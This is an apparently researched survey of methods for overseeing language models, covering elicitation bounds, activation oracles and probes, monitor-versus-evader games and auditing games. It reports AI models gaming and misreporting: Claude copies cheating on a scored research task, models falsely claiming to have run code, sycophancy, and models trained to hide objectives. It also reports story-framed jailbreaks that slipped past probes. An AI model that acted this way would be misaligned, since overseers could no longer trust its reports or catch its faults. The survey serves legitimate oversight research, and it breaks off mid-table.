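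Transluce's next project, *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (2025), looked for that kind of failure and required the investigators to write realistic messages. It produced the example of Qwen recommending self-injury, and it also found models getting angry with users and reinforcing their delusions. According to Transluce's summary on *3b1b Talent*, the recruitment page of the mathematics video channel 3Blue1Brown, the subjects also included Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3, which is many times larger than the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

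### How the propensity bound works

Trial and error works badly when the behaviour is rare. If a prompt produces a harmful reply once in a thousand tries, a sample of 100 replies has a 90% chance of containing no harmful ones. The prompt then looks no better than one that never works, so the investigator has nothing to learn from.

Transluce's propensity bound solves this by giving each prompt a score before anyone has seen a success. For a prompt x, a second source of replies, called q, deliberately produces replies y that show the behaviour. It could be the subject model with an added instruction to misbehave. The bound is the average, over the replies that q produces, of

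log p(y|x) − log q(y|x) + λ × judge's score.

This is close to the reward formula for Transluce's planned general overseer, but it has no term for how likely the prompt is, because the prompt here is fixed.

Suppose that, on one prompt, the subject gives a harmless reply 99.9% of the time and two harmful replies, A and B, 0.05% of the time each. The judge gives A and B a score of 1 and the harmless reply 0, and λ is 10. With natural logarithms, the averages are:

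| What q writes | log p(y\|x) | −log q(y\|x) | λ × judge's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the harmless reply | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Always A | −7.6 | 0.0 | 10 | 2.4 |
| A or B, equally often | −7.6 | 0.7 | 10 | 3.1 |

The middle term matters because B is as likely as A, so the subject is twice as likely to give a harmful reply as A alone would suggest.

If every reply from q scores 1, subtracting λ from the total and undoing the logarithm gives a probability. The 3.1 in the last row converts to one in 1,000, the true rate of harmful replies. The 2.4 converts to one in 2,000, a lower bound that is below the true rate because q missed B.

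The investigator can now tell this prompt from a worse one, because the same calculation would give about 0.1 if the harmful replies had a combined probability of only one in 20,000. The choice of λ limits how rare a harmful reply can be and still raise the total. When λ is 10, a harmful reply rarer than about one in 22,000 lowers the total, so q does better by writing the harmless one.

The first term also has a practical drawback, because it requires the exact probability that the subject would give a reply it did not write. For a closed model, getting that probability requires grey-box access.

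### Whether the search carries over to new cases

An investigator would be much more useful if it did not need new training for every behaviour. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) tested whether training carries over by training one investigator on eight behaviours and trying it on 39 others. Investigators trained with the propensity bound had substantial success on the new behaviours, so at least some of their skill was general.

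Results seem to carry over less well between subject models. *BLOOM-WILT* (2026) used a different search method to elicit eight behaviours, including political bias, deception and resistance to being shut down. The replies it elicited from one model were usually improbable for the others. An investigator's skill might transfer even if the replies don't, but overseers can't assume that a list of one model's failures describes another model.

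The search itself does scale. By July 2026, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues had automatically elicited more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour from frontier models (*WeirdChat*, 2026). They also observed that such behaviours have become harder to find as models have improved.

In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri estimated the actual rate of harmful behaviours in Qwen 3 4B, not just a lower bound. They used a version of the model with less safety training, in which these behaviours are common, to infer the rate in the normal version. This took a thirtieth of the samples that simple counting would need. Developers usually have less safety-trained versions of their own models, but an outsider examining a closed model doesn't.

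### Answering questions about activations

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about the activations of another model, called the subject. It is usually a copy of the subject with an adapter, a small set of extra weights. Researchers train the adapter on questions with known answers and leave the original weights unchanged. To query the oracle, they run the subject on a text, record its activations and insert them into the oracle in place of ordinary words. Then they ask a question in English, such as what the subject will write next.

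MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes a test by Karvonen and colleagues in which models hid a secret word. The oracles recovered 21% of the words, compared with 4% for the best alternative method of reading activations. The oracles had trained only on the original model, before anyone gave it a secret. Fornasiere and colleagues have since questioned whether overseers can rely on having a clean original model, because a real model may develop unwanted behavior at any of several stages of training.

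Oracles also sometimes make things up, and a user who gets a fluent answer has no easy way to check it. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, tried to fix this by splitting the overseer into two parts. The first, an encoder, reduces the activations of Llama 3.1 8B to a short list of concepts, marking only 16 of the 32,768 concepts in its dictionary as active for each token. The second, a decoder, receives only this list and a question. People can therefore look up the concepts behind an answer, using descriptions from Choi and colleagues' neuron method.

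Most of the training needed no labels. The researchers cut passages of web text into three pieces of 16 tokens each. Llama read the first two, the encoder compressed its activations from the second, and the decoder had to predict the third. For the decoder to predict well, the encoder had to pass on the information in the activations that was most useful for predicting the next piece. The researchers then fine-tuned the decoder on questions about what Llama was assuming about its user, such as whether the person was married.

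In one test, a user asked Llama for a very large prime number and supplied the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When the researchers asked Llama whether it had used a shortcut, it tended to invent some clever mathematics. The decoders often revealed that it had used the shortcut. In another test, prompts tricked Llama into giving dangerous instructions as part of a story about a dream. The decoder detected the danger in half of these cases, and no other method reached 30%.

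The concept list made the answers easier to check but sometimes less accurate. On the most complicated kind of trick prompt, the decoder's success more than tripled when it received the full activations instead of the list. The best decoder in the prime-number test also worked without the list.

With more training data, the decoder's predictions kept improving, but the concepts stopped becoming much easier to interpret at around 100 million tokens. An older method, the sparse autoencoder, which compresses activations and then reconstructs them, overtook the new one when the autoencoder could use 50 concepts at a time. Huang and colleagues suspect that the encoder stopped learning anything new because their prediction task was too easy. Compute was probably not the obstacle, since the version they used in most tests needed at most about 10¹⁹ operations, a millionth of the threshold in Anthropic's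 policy proposal. The results are weak evidence against the idea that plentiful data is enough for good oversight, because the choice of task also mattered.

The concept list can help check a surprising answer, but how much it helps varies. When Llama refused harmful requests, it usually said it was concerned for the user's safety. The decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time, and a concept with a legal description was active in 48 of 50 cases. But that description also mentions full stops, so the concept may have been active because of punctuation instead. The evidence was stronger when Llama claimed that 9.11 was greater than 9.9. Concepts related to dates were active in over 90% of those cases, and earlier work had shown that suppressing date-related neurons corrected the mistake.

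### An observer inside the model

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports the best results of these experiments. It adds a third role, the observer, to the usual user and assistant. The observer and the assistant share the weights of Qwen3.6-27B, but training rewards the observer only for being right about the assistant. The observer's answers do not appear in the assistant's conversation.

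The researchers trained the observer on about 50,000 questions. For half of them, it had to predict how Qwen would respond to a prompt, such as how it would begin its reply. The other half were about replies that Qwen had written under a hidden instruction, such as to talk like a pirate. Because the observer and the assistant share weights, the researchers also trained the assistant to keep behaving as before.

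The researchers then tested the observer on five kinds of misbehaviour that were not in its training, including sycophancy. When they asked neutrally whether someone was wrong not to tip when collecting food, Qwen said no in 14 of 15 replies. When the user said the person was wrong, Qwen agreed in four of five. The observer saw only a conversation that included the user's opinion, and had to judge whether Qwen would have answered differently without it. A one-word reply contains almost no evidence of this, so an overseer that reads only the text has to guess.

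The other tests covered wrong answers to science questions that came with a stated plan to cause harm, cheating on coding tasks, false claims to be human or to have run code, and numerical estimates that shifted when a charity stood to gain. The table gives the average AUROC across all five.

| Method | What it requires from Qwen | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Observer role | Training the weights | 0.907 |
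| Same training without a separate role | Training the weights | 0.877 |
| Training the assistant to be honest | Training the weights | 0.864 |
| GLM-5.3, a larger model, reading the text | Transcripts | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | Weights and activations | 0.796 |
| Asking the assistant afterwards | A normal conversation | 0.776 |
| Inkling-Small, trained on the observer's data | Transcripts and sample replies | 0.684 |
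| Nemotron 3 Super, trained on the observer's data | Transcripts and sample replies | 0.647 |

The observer's lead over the honesty-trained assistant is smaller than it looks, because a special prompt raised the assistant's score to 0.884. Some of the tests were also small, including the one on cheating, which had only 40 items.

These figures come from answers given without reasoning. When every method could reason before stating a probability, the observer scored 0.823 and GLM-5.3 scored 0.822. The observer had started at 0.719 and needed further training to reach that score. The researchers think part of the drop from 0.907 comes from the answer format, because a stated percentage is cruder than the probabilities inside the model. Still, people are likely to use a strong outside monitor with reasoning switched on, and in that setting the observer was no more accurate. It did need less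 computation. GLM-5.3 is a much larger model and wrote about 6,000 tokens per judgement in one of the tests, while the observer averaged around 1,700 by the end of its training.

### Does the overseer need the subject's weights?

The researchers gave the observer's training data to Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super to find out whether the observer's success came from the data or from sharing Qwen's weights. Both models are larger than Qwen but did far worse than the observer. The paper concludes that access to the weights gives an overseer an advantage.

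That may be right, but these two scores are weaker evidence for it than they seem. GLM-5.3 also had no access to Qwen's weights and no special training, yet it scored 0.828. The trained outsiders fell furthest behind where Qwen had falsely claimed to be human or to have run code, lies a careful reader can often spot in the text. GLM-5.3 scored 0.995 on these and the observer 0.984, but neither trained outsider got above 0.63, according to the paper's appendix. Whether the training suited them badly or they were poor judges to begin with, their scores underestimate what a good outside monitor could do. The appendix also gives Inkling-Small's best average as 0.663, slightly below the figure in the main text.

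A different test in the same paper is more convincing. Each method received only a user's prompt and answered multiple-choice questions about the reply Qwen would give. The activation oracle was right 71% of the time and the observer 63%, compared with 48% for GLM-5.3 and 43% for a trained outsider. General capability helps less here, because the right answer depends on how Qwen tends to reply.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) similarly found that, after fine-tuning, models explained their own computations better than other models could, even when the other models were more capable. But Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that models trained to predict their own behaviour do not always predict it better than other models do.

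Access to the weights seems likely to help, but the size of the benefit is unclear. The gap between 0.907 and 0.828 combines the effects of access and special training. Separating them would require a strong outside monitor that had learned about Qwen from well-chosen data. Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super were poor substitutes for such a monitor.

Training an observer inside the model also changes the assistant. Its replies became shorter, and only 70% of the observer's training answers about Qwen's typical behaviour still matched its new replies. An outside auditor who trained an observer into a copy of a model would therefore be studying a slightly different model from the one in use.

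Developers might welcome the change, because every other method worked better on average on the new assistant. The score for asking the assistant about its behaviour rose from 0.776 to 0.892. The researchers don't know why. They still advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant.

### Help from commercial models

None of these projects required anyone to train a frontier-scale model. They did rely on commercial models for much of the writing and judging.

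| Experiment | Main subject model | Work done by commercial models | Access to the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron descriptions | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions used in training | Activations |
| Investigators (Li and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o-mini wrote the criteria for replies | Probabilities of replies |
| Predictive Concept Decoders | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5-mini judged the answers | Weights and activations |
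| Observer role | Qwen3.6-27B | Claude models wrote the training questions; Claude, GPT and Gemini models helped to build and label the tests | Training the weights |

In *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, Steinhardt described the neuron project as a cheap pipeline of 8-billion-parameter open-weight models. That is true of the finished tools, but their ability came partly from GPT-4o-mini. Describing every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B cost about $16,000 in OpenAI fees and $5,000 in computing for the simulator. A university department could afford this, so such work depends more on a company being willing to supply its model than on having a developer's budget.

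Commercial helper models also make mistakes that end up in the overseer's training data. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the observer's questions about hidden instructions in batches of five, with each question about a different reply to the same prompt. In 15% of these examples, the answer Haiku wrote contained a quotation from one of the other replies. The observer did well anyway, but such errors would matter more if the subject's misbehaviour were subtle.

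Open-weight models could probably take over most of this work. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, found in an earlier comparison that open-weight models explained features of a model's activations only somewhat worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for about $1,300 instead of $8,500. Choi and colleagues had to use an open-weight model as their simulator because most commercial models did not provide the probabilities the simulator needed. Training the same overseer once with a commercial helper and once with an open-weight one would test the substitution directly.

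The observer experiment requires access to the subject model, so outsiders can't repeat it on a closed model such as Claude without the developer's help. The experiments on models' internals used subjects with 8 or 27 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. They show that modest training can produce a useful specialist for models of that size.

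## Comparisons of weaker and stronger overseers

If skill at oversight rises with general capability, outsiders who use weaker models will be worse overseers than the developers they want to check. Researchers have tested this by giving weaker and stronger models the same oversight tasks.

### Games between an overseer and its subject

The most direct comparison uses Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict who will win. Engels and colleagues had language models play games in which one player, the Guard, oversees another, the Houdini, which tries to get past it. Each model received one rating for its skill as a Guard and another for its skill as a Houdini, based on its wins and losses. If these ratings are E_G and E_H, the Guard's chance of winning is

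p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

Players with equal ratings each win half the time. A Guard rated 100 points below its opponent wins 36% of games, one rated 200 points below wins 24%, and one rated 400 points below wins about 9%.

The researchers measured general capability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. A 400-point gap means that people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven. The researchers then fitted a line to show how skill at each game rose with general capability.

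The slope of this line determines how much worse a weaker overseer does at the game. Suppose one Guard beats a certain Houdini half the time, and a second Guard has 400 points less general capability. If the slope is 1, the second Guard is also 400 points worse at the game and wins only 9% of the time. If the slope is 0.25, it is 100 points worse and wins 36% of the time.

The slopes differed a lot between the four games:

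| Game | What the Guard has to do | Guard's skill as capability rises | Houdini's skill as capability rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly the killer | Rises | Rises more slowly |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Rises | Stays flat |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden flaw in a program | Barely rises | Rises steeply |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | Rises | Stays mostly flat |

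Engels and colleagues were most worried by Backdoor Code, where Houdinis gained much more from general capability than Guards did. But for outsiders, how much the Guard improves with general capability matters more. An outsider and a developer who examine the same model face the same Houdini, so the outsider is at a disadvantage only if a stronger Guard does better. Stronger Guards hardly did better in Backdoor Code, but they did in the other three games, and those three results count against the separation claim.

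In Backdoor Code, stronger Houdinis won more often mainly because their altered programs were more likely to work. When the programs did work, the Guards were no more likely to miss flaws written by stronger models, so this trend is also less alarming than it looks. But the flaws were simpler than real ones and often obvious to people.

The Debate result may overstate how much worse weak judges are at evaluating arguments. Its main version used TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and a capable judge may know many of the answers before the debate starts. Some of that judge's advantage would then come from knowing the facts rather than from evaluating arguments better. On BoolQ, another question set, more capable judges did hardly any better.

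### Overseeing a much stronger model in steps

A weak overseer can oversee a much stronger model indirectly, through a series of steps that must all succeed. It checks a slightly stronger model, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next one, and so on up to the target.

Suppose skill rises point for point with general capability, the target is 500 points more capable than the trusted model, and a Houdini is 200 points less skilled than a Guard of equal capability. If the trusted model oversees the target directly, the Guard is 300 points behind and wins 15% of the time. With one model in between, each Guard is 50 points behind and wins 43% of the time, so both steps succeed 18% of the time. With two models in between, each Guard is slightly ahead and wins 55% of the time, but all three steps succeed only 16% of the time, so two steps are best in this example.

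Engels and colleagues used the lines from their games to calculate the chance of success when the target is 400 points more capable than the trusted model. With the best number of steps, it was 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The figure for Debate is only slightly better than the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random.

These are rough estimates. Nobody played out the full chains, and the calculation treats the steps as independent, although a mistake in one step could affect the next. The Houdinis were ordinary models following instructions to deceive, and models that learned to deceive in training may behave differently.

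The Guards also had no special training in oversight, so the results suggest that an outsider who asks a much weaker general-purpose chatbot to oversee a frontier model will usually fail. A model trained for oversight could do better than its general capability would predict, as Transluce's observer did when it matched a much larger outside model.

### More computation and more to read

A weaker monitor can make up some of the difference with a stronger one by reasoning for longer. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, introduced a measure of monitorability, which is roughly how well a monitor can tell what an agent is doing. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code. The researchers developed three families of tests in which a monitor looked for evidence about the agent's behaviour.

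When a weak monitor watched a strong agent, giving the monitor more computation for reasoning improved the results. Showing it the agent's chain of thought improved them further and increased the benefit of the extra computation. In practical settings, monitors that read the chain of thought did better than those that saw only the agent's actions.

This is encouraging for outsiders who can afford the computing, but only if they can read the agent's reasoning. Developers can read it when they monitor their own models, while outsiders see only what developers choose to show them. Some of developers' advantage as overseers may come from better access rather than a stronger monitor.

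The agent's design also affects how easy it is to monitor. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a smaller model that reasoned for longer could be easier to monitor than an equally capable larger model that reasoned less. The smaller model cost more to run, so a company would have to pay extra to make its agent easier for others to oversee. Asking the agent follow-up questions and showing the monitor its new reasoning also helped, and an outsider could do this without seeing the weights.

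Capability still affects how well monitors perform when they have the same information. The *Progress Report* (2026) from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, summarises a January experiment in which more capable models were better monitors.

### Small detectors that read activations

The monitors described so far are language models that read text. An activation probe is a much smaller program that reads the subject model's activations. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. If three activations are 2, −1 and 0.5 and their weights are 1, 0.5 and 2, the total is 2 − 0.5 + 1 = 2.5. A standard formula converts this total into a probability of 0.92 that the text contains what the probe was trained to detect.

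Probes take little compute because they reuse computation the subject model has already done. To answer a question about medicine, for example, the model has to compute a representation of the question's meaning, and the probe only needs to read that representation. A separate monitor has to process the whole text again.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared the accuracy of probes with that of language-model monitors. They trained the probes on Llama 3.3 70B's activations to recognise conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote the training examples and labelled the test conversations. The probes' average AUROC was above 0.91, similar to that of monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and they used about a millionth of the compute. Monitors with 27 and 70 billion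 parameters were more accurate than the probes.

The gap was wider at a low false positive rate of 1%, where the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%. If 100 of 10,000 conversations were high-stakes, each monitor would raise about 99 false alarms, but the language model would catch 12 more of the high-stakes conversations.

Adding 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used made it noticeably better, and with more examples it overtook the 70-billion-parameter monitor. The comparison favours the probe, because the researchers did not train the large monitors on the same examples. Still, the result fits the idea that data about a narrow task can make up for a lack of general capability.

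Probes can also make silly mistakes. One gave a high-stakes label to a question about leaving through emergency exit doors to collect a food delivery, but the label changed when the researchers removed the word "emergency".

### Probes on commercial models

Google DeepMind has deployed probes on its Gemini models to detect people seeking help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compared several probe designs with language models that read the same requests. It combined the error rates into one score that weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

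On this score, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an error of 2.04%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.21%, the researchers' chosen probe 2.64%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the smallest language model, 3.71%. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models. Pro is the most capable of the three Gemini models but did no better than Flash, which suggests that more general capability can stop helping with a narrow task. The error margins were wide, so the order of the top few methods may not reflect real differences between them.

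The average also combines very different results. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised the attacks as part of a story, the chosen probe missed 42% of them, while Flash missed 21%. On other well-known tricks, the probe missed 2.4% and Flash missed 8.7%. None of the methods was close to reliable against people who were trying to fool it.

A standard type of probe trained on short requests missed 88% of attacks hidden in very long ones. Training it on long inputs fixed this but cost 22 times as much. A different design gave a similar improvement by scoring short stretches of text separately, so that a lot of harmless text can't mask a few dangerous words.

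Using both kinds of monitor gave the best results. The probe classified the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. McKenzie and colleagues also found that combining a probe with a language model usually worked better than using either alone, although adding a probe did not make their strongest language model more accurate.

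More recently, a probe beat a large language model on one important test. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe with about 350,000 parameters on Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from their company, Reflection AI. The probe reads Beam's activations at every token and keeps a running memory of the conversation, so it can connect a suspicious command with an earlier request.

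The researchers adjusted every monitor to flag no more than about 5% of harmless sessions in a separate sample. The probe then caught 93.1% of harmful passages in long sessions with AI agents, while Kimi K3, a large general-purpose model, caught 72.7%. The probe was trained on more than a million labelled passages, whereas Kimi scored each passage after one reading, with no training for the task, so the gap does not show that Kimi had less knowledge of hacking.

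Language models had also produced those labels. For each passage, they worked through a long series of questions about the company's policy, which took far more computation than Kimi's single reading. Alfano and colleagues point out that the probe could therefore outperform a language model's quick reading without outperforming the slower process that produced its training labels. Capable models did much of the work of creating the probe, but they did it only once, before anyone used it.

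Kimi did better in other situations. In 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the probe raised false alarms in about 18 and Kimi in one, although Kimi scored whole sessions while the probe scored every token. On single requests, the probe caught 67.6% of harmful requests at the strictest setting, compared with Kimi's 57.6%, but it wrongly flagged 2% of harmless requests, compared with Kimi's 0.13%. Kimi was also slightly more accurate overall at low false positive rates.

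The main results from the three projects are:

| What the monitors looked for | Measure | Probe | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conversations | Share caught at a 1% false positive rate | 43% | 55% (best tested) |
| Requests for help with cyberattacks | Weighted error (lower is better) | 2.64% | 2.04% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Harmful passages in agents' work | Share caught, with a 5% target for false alarms | 93.1% | 72.7% (Kimi K3) |

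### What outsiders can do with probes

These results partly support the separation claim. A tiny overseer can compete with a language model many thousands of times its size if it has good training data and a narrow task. But it also needs the subject model's activations, which outsiders can't get from a closed model without the developer's help. Google and Reflection AI had access to the activations because they were working on their own models.

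An outsider who has only transcripts could feed them to an open-weight model and apply the probe to that model. Reflection AI did something similar when it ran sessions written by other models through Beam to prepare its training data. This would lose much of the saving, because the outsider would have to run the open-weight model on every transcript. The probe would also measure how the open-weight model processed the text, so it might miss anything the subject model had computed but not written down.

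Access to a model's activations may not matter much for some tasks. A good reader can recognise a request for help with a cyberattack from the text alone. McKenzie and colleagues consider it an open question whether some dangerous states are detectable only from activations. If so, access will matter more for finding a model's hidden objectives than for catching misuse by people.

There is also less evidence on hidden objectives. Alfano and colleagues tested their probe on human misuse of a model, and describe a model that deliberately tries to avoid detection as a separate problem. A probe needs labelled examples of what it is meant to detect, and these are much easier to collect for cyberattacks than for behaviour that nobody has seen yet.

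### Judges that make the same mistakes

So far, stronger overseers have seemed better than weaker ones, or at least no worse. But a strong overseer may share blind spots with the capable model it oversees, and it can't correct a mistake that it would make itself.

Two accurate models will agree on most questions even if their mistakes are unrelated, so error consistency measures only the agreement beyond that level. Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results would match on 82%. If their results actually match on 91%, that is 9 points above chance out of a possible 18, and their error consistency is 0.5. A score of 0 means no more overlap than chance would produce, and 1 means complete overlap.

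Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounting for how confident each model was. They then had nine models judge written answers from many others, without showing the judges the correct answers.

All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were similar to their own. The average correlation between similarity and marks was 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On a multiple-choice version of the same test with known answers, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama 3.1 70B scored 51%.

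Similarity and accuracy tend to go together, so some of that correlation only reflects good judges recognising good answers. Adjusting for accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.45 for the four largest judges and between 0.60 and 0.65 for the others. The bias was therefore weaker in the largest judges but still present.

This may give outsiders an advantage. If a developer uses one version of its model to judge another, the two may share blind spots. An outsider with a less capable but different model could notice things that the developer's judge would miss.

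Goel and colleagues found some support for this by training models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from models with 1 to 3 billion, which had first learned the task themselves. Across 15 tasks, the larger models' average accuracy rose by 7.4 points from 75.1%, although the small models had been only 4.1 points ahead of them. The gains were largest on tasks where the small and large models had made different mistakes, which suggests that the small models had learned things the large ones had not.

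The advantage may be shrinking. In a comparison of 130 models, more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The researchers do not know why. All the evidence on similarity is correlational, because nobody has a good way to make a model less similar to another without also making it worse. If the trend continues, using a rival company's model as the judge will provide less independence than it seems. Outside organisations would also gain little from their independence if they all used the same few commercial models as judges.

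### Whether safety scores just measure capability

Apparent progress in safety research may only reflect more capable models. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested this by comparing models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capability.

They took the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and similar abilities, and put the tests on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results, and they used its value for each model as that model's capability score.

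They then ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, and calculated Spearman's correlation, which measures how well the two rankings match. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relationship and −1 means opposite rankings. If four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 for capability and 1, 3, 2, 4 for safety, the correlation is 0.8. The table shows some of the results, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer or better.

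| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally in decisions | 0.33 |
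| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |

For comparison, the ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other. Several safety benchmarks therefore correlated with capability at least as strongly as capability tests usually correlate with each other. A developer could improve its scores on these benchmarks just by training a larger model, and present the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing".

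QuALITY and GPQA matter most here because researchers often use them in experiments on overseeing stronger models. The high correlations are a good reason to doubt claims of better oversight that rest on these scores alone. But the correlations do not show that skill at oversight depends on capability, because the benchmarks measure how well a model answers the questions itself, which is a different task from judging someone else's answers. A fair test of an oversight method would compare results with and without it on the same models.

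More capable models scored higher on benchmarks of ethical knowledge, but benchmarks of behaviour showed that they were also more sycophantic. General progress was clearly not going to solve sycophancy by itself, so separate research on it could still help.

Later studies also found weak links between capability and behaviour. *PropensityBench* (2025) tested whether models tended to make dangerous choices while carrying out tasks, and found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and Chatbot Arena ratings. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined safety benchmarks for agents. Capability had a correlation of −0.45 with the misalignment results among its first 21 models and −0.16 after 19 newer models were added, though the change could be due to chance. Across 41 models, capability had a correlation of 0.34 with resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards).

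Part of the difficulty is that safety benchmarks don't measure a single quality. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that tests of the same capability usually ranked models in a similar order. Tests of the same safety concept often did not, and for bias and refusal some of the rankings were unrelated or reversed. A concept like bias may cover several different things, so the paper does not attribute the disagreement to poor design. Whether safety appears to follow capability therefore depends heavily on the choice of benchmark.

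### Models that do oversight research

Even if small overseers work well, researchers increasingly use AI models to help invent them. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to improve a method for supervising a stronger model with a weaker one.

The weaker model, a Qwen with half a billion parameters, taught a student model, a Qwen with 4 billion. The aim was for the student to become much better than its teacher. Anthropic scored each method by how much of the gap between the teacher's performance and the student's potential performance it closed. For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student could reach 80% with perfect training, a method that gets the student to 65% scores 0.25.

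Two human researchers spent seven days adjusting four of the most promising existing methods and reached 0.23. The nine Claudes had somewhere to run experiments, a forum for sharing results and a server that scored their ideas. After five more days and a combined 800 hours of work, they reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the humans, who had far fewer hours to work. The task also suited automation unusually well, because a computer could score every attempt. Anthropic chose it partly for that reason and says that most problems in alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as intended, are much less clear-cut.

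The Claudes' best method carried over partly to new tasks, scoring 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-sized commercial model, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic thinks the test may have been too simple to show one, but the Claudes may also have found tricks that worked only on the small models they were studying.

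Some of the Claudes also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, and told the student to choose it without consulting the teacher. Another was supposed to have the student predict whether code was correct, but ran the code instead. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries. People still had to check the methods as well as the scores, and this checking could become the slowest part of the research if models can produce ideas faster than anyone can verify them.

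This kind of automation could help outsiders as well as developers. Opus 4.6 is a commercial model, both Qwen models are open-weight, and Anthropic published its code and data. A small research group could afford only a few similar projects, but it would gain more from the help than a large company that can already hire hundreds of researchers.

Developers still have an advantage because they get the newest models first. How much that matters depends on whether stronger models find better methods or just find the same ones sooner, which an experiment with only one model can't show. Developers can also test new methods on the systems they sell. An outside group could have repeated most of Anthropic's experiment, but not the trial on Sonnet 4, where the method failed.

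## Tests in which auditors search for planted flaws

The overseers described so far mostly knew what they were looking for. An auditor who receives an unfamiliar model usually doesn't, and if the audit finds nothing, nobody can tell whether the auditor missed something. Auditing games avoid this problem by having one team train a model to have a hidden flaw and a second team look for it without knowing what it is. Because the first team knows the flaw, it can score the second team's answer.

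Auditing games can also help show what access outside auditors need. Researchers can give auditors different kinds of access to the same model and count how often they find the planted flaw. If auditors who can only chat with the model do as well as those who read its activations, outsiders lose little when a developer keeps the activations private.

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early auditing game in 2025. They trained a model to exploit systematic mistakes in reward models and to conceal that objective. Reward models learn to imitate human ratings and then score another model's replies during training. For example, if reward models wrongly favoured recipes with chocolate, the model would add chocolate whether or not people wanted it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of human auditors found the hidden objective. Their techniques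 included sparse autoencoders, which read activations. The result was encouraging, but it came from one model and four teams, and auditors can't repeat the game once they have learned the answer.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

AuditBench replaces the human auditors with an AI investigator that can repeat the audit any number of times. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours were obvious, such as flattering every user, while others appeared only in certain situations, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

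The researchers instilled each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on invented documents that described it. The models often confessed when asked, so the researchers then trained them not to, using two methods. The milder method showed the models examples of replies that did not reveal the behaviour, and the harsher one also penalised confessions. The researchers built a matching set from a smaller model, Qwen3 14B, for others to use.

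Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, acted as the investigator. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then listed ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any of the ten was right. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

| What the investigator could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
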